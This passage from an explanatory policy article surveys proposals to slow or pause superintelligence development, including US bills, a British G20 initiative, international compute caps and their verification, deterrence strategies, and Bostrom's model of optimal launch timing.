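| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for harm to third parties |
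| Power to limit the pace | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to control over timing. Hashim and colleagues quote its central provision, which would let the regulator make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a company could not avoid the rules by keeping a model to itself.

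A limit on inputs such as compute is easier to enforce in advance than a limit on capabilities. An inspector can count chips before a training run starts, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. If a model turns out to exceed a capability limit, the regulator can forbid its use, but the company already has it. However, the regulator would have to keep tightening a limit on inputs as algorithms improved.

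The biggest problem is the schedule. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. At twice the old pace of progress, those 18 months would bring three years' worth of advances.

The act is also only a discussion draft, with a single Republican sponsor. The original FRONTIER Act had more support from both parties when the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it in July. That version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients, but it would also have overridden some new state laws. Obernolte, a Republican, is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill. The proposals have become stronger over the autumn, but not clearly more likely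 to pass.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

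On his own, Burnham can do little about the timing of superintelligence, because the companies closest to building it are mostly American. Britain could pass its own law, as a parliamentary committee urged in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would affect development only if those two governments chose to act on it.

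## Plans for a slowdown and whether they could work

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would need something it could count or inspect to check that the other was complying. Most plans use compute for this. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in huge data centres that are hard to hide. People can also measure a model's training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips performed.

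Few companies can supply the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to one of the plans, names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. All of these companies are in the United States or China, or in places that depend on those two countries.

China is far behind the United States in AI computing capacity. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated on 6 November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

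Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How a limit on compute weakens

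Under a fixed limit on training compute, models can keep improving as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises g-fold a year, then after t years a training run at the limit achieves what would have taken g^t times as much compute at the start.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 1.7 times | 3 times | 16 times |
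| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| 10-fold | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

A limit could also slow this growth, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If a cap on experiments made efficiency take two years to triple instead of one, annual growth would fall from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold. The size of this effect is unknown, since it depends on whether useful experiments have to get larger as models do.

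Progress in algorithms is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the 3-fold annual rate. Governments could anticipate steady progress and tighten the limit, but they might get no warning of a jump like that.

A limit on training does not restrict how many copies of an existing model a company runs, so Aguirre would cap the compute used for both training and running models. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to halt training before anyone built AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control the AI's use too, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have built such AI.

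### A halt or a moving ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early proposal for such a limit, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Among later plans, the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is stricter than most. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and those above 10^22 would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. The coalition would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models.

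These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If each H100 does 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster poses little danger at first. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, in two years the same 16 chips could match a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today in just over five months, which is why the draft also bans research.

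The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a delay instead of a halt. The group, which also produced "AI 2027", calls its scenario "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries work on safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

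According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would continue to train models below a capability limit, which the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development once AI was about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use that AI, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

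The planners estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That timeline looks optimistic unless the deal also slows research on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, then in less than four years the hidden 1.5% could do as much as all of a country's chips can do now.

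Getting the US and China to agree may be harder than counting their chips. The planners think China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from a deal that kept the two countries level. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* replies that the US is most likely to reject the very concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Both governments would probably have to fear superintelligence more than they valued being ahead before they would agree.

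The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing, but has no actual procedures for making decisions. If the countries disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to raise the ceiling, even perfect inspections would not settle the disagreement.

### How inspectors would catch cheating

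In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) found workable ways to check some agreements on AI, but expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A data centre is much easier to inspect than a fleet of drones. Harack also found that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements.

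Inspectors at a data centre would have to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. During training, chips exchange large updates to the model, while a chatbot's answers contain little data. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Developers could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow secret training without ruling it out.

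Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work and see whether the results match. If they check one computation in a thousand, someone who cheats 3,000 times has a 5% chance of going undetected. But rerunning the work could expose a company's methods or its customers' data. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so governments that wanted to use it in 2028 would have to start soon.

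Research on algorithms leaves fewer traces. To detect it, Scher and colleagues would rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because as AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it.

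### Plans that need no treaty

A government could begin with the companies on its own territory. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and placing independent auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. They also want governments and data centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular kinds of automated research.

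A government can set a speed limit on AI progress without predicting when progress will accelerate, because a limit set at the existing pace slows nobody until then. If the United States had set one at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, it would now be slowing Anthropic, which METR estimates has been progressing about twice as fast. A draft bill in Congress would allow such limits, but they would not bind foreign developers.

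*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Under this plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sought dominance would expect the others to sabotage its AI projects, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres.

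The threat of sabotage works only if both sides judge the danger similarly. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if its rival gained dominance and 20 points in the conflict that sabotage would cause. It gains from striking if it thinks the rival's project has more than a 20% chance of bringing dominance. If it puts the chance at 30% while the rival puts it at 5%, the rival will carry on, expecting no attack, and the government will strike. Such disagreements are likely with AI because nobody can measure well how close an intelligence explosion is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

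The research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open, a strategy it calls Freedom of Action (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). The government would invest in AI safety, tools for monitoring compute and verifying agreements, modernised security agencies and emergency plans. RAND also considers seven strategies that are more definite, from a verified global moratorium to acceleration. The best choice depends on five unknowns, such as how close the danger is and whether countries can restrain themselves.

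Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. RAND's advice is sensible under uncertainty, but some options expire. A moratorium based on compute gets harder to enforce every year, so a government that waits to learn whether it needs one may find that it no longer works. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes another RAND strategy, which does not try to restrict the pace and concentrates on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

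| Plan | What it restricts | Who enforces it | How cheating would come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research on better AI | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Plan A by the AI Futures Project | Capability, under a rising ceiling | The United States and China jointly | Auditors in data centres and chip factories |
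| Speed limits suggested by Chan and colleagues | Growth in capability per period | National governments | Auditors inside companies |
| Deterrence, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Attempts to dominate other states | Rival states, by sabotage | Mainly espionage |
| Freedom of Action, proposed by RAND | Nothing yet | The United States, if it later chooses a restriction | Monitoring of compute at home and abroad |

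Chan and colleagues also recommend war games. In one series, Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported from 43 of these games that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises of its own while preparing "AI 2027".

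Simulation games are weak evidence about what governments would do, because the organisers write the rules and the players have little at stake. They are more useful for finding practical gaps, such as uncertainty about who has the authority to shut down a data centre at short notice.

### How a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists many ways a pause could do harm. One is that hardware and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them to train new models. Suppose a pause lasts three years, and each year the stock of chips doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples. When the pause ends, developers can suddenly train with 216 times as much effective compute (8 × 27), and people have had no chance to get used to the models that would have come in between.

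Governments could prevent most of this jump by lifting the limit in steps, as Plan A does with its ceiling, or by restricting chip production and research as well. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. The danger is greatest if a pause collapses, because nobody controls how fast development resumes.

A pause might also come too early, and people might then decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Scher and colleagues would accept the risk of stopping too early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A pause could also drive work into secret or military projects. Their proposed agreement would cover governments' own projects, which a purely national pause might exempt.

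The power to enforce a slowdown can be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow down every company except its favourite, and Bostrom worries that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

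*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that Plan A mainly regulates chips that cost around $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. The largest successful decentralised training run, which pooled chips in many places, reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. These are good reasons to think a short pause would not require monitoring ordinary computers. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run of that size could match today's frontier models in a little over six years, or in three years if efficiency grew tenfold annually. A longer pause would therefore have to restrict research or monitor ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

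A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that each time the launch date arrives, people may find the danger more vivid than the distant benefits and postpone again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant actor or international body controlled the timing. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has exit conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, but no end date.

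*Introducing Plan A* expresses more concern that a deal would fall apart, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two. A treaty could also expire on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. This would make a permanent ban less likely but give each member a regular chance to leave.

### The lives lost by waiting

The most serious harm from delay may be the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

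He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 97%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate s. (If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is 0.105.) The wait that maximises expected years of life is:

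t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, launching at once is optimal in the model. Equivalently, the optimal time to launch is as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

| Yearly cut in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
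| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The acceptable risks depend heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk in the 10% row would fall from 19% to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The wait also depends on how people value the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting future years by 3% annually lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, but if life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears.

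Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of short delays, and therefore the case for hurrying. Its constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age. Putting that rate into his formula reduces the acceptable risk in the 10% row to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% then justifies a wait of more than 11 years.

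In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. Counting future generations as well makes extinction a far greater loss, and he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would use it to defend acceleration even though its calculation sets aside nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more complex moral view.

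The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But they may not want one. Olle Häggström, who is 58, replied in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the dangerous system itself, so he would move quickly until then and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He prefers that the leading developer use its own lead for this pause, because that needs no enforcement agency and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between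 rivals, who would have to start tracking chips and building inspection technology years before they knew when they would need it.
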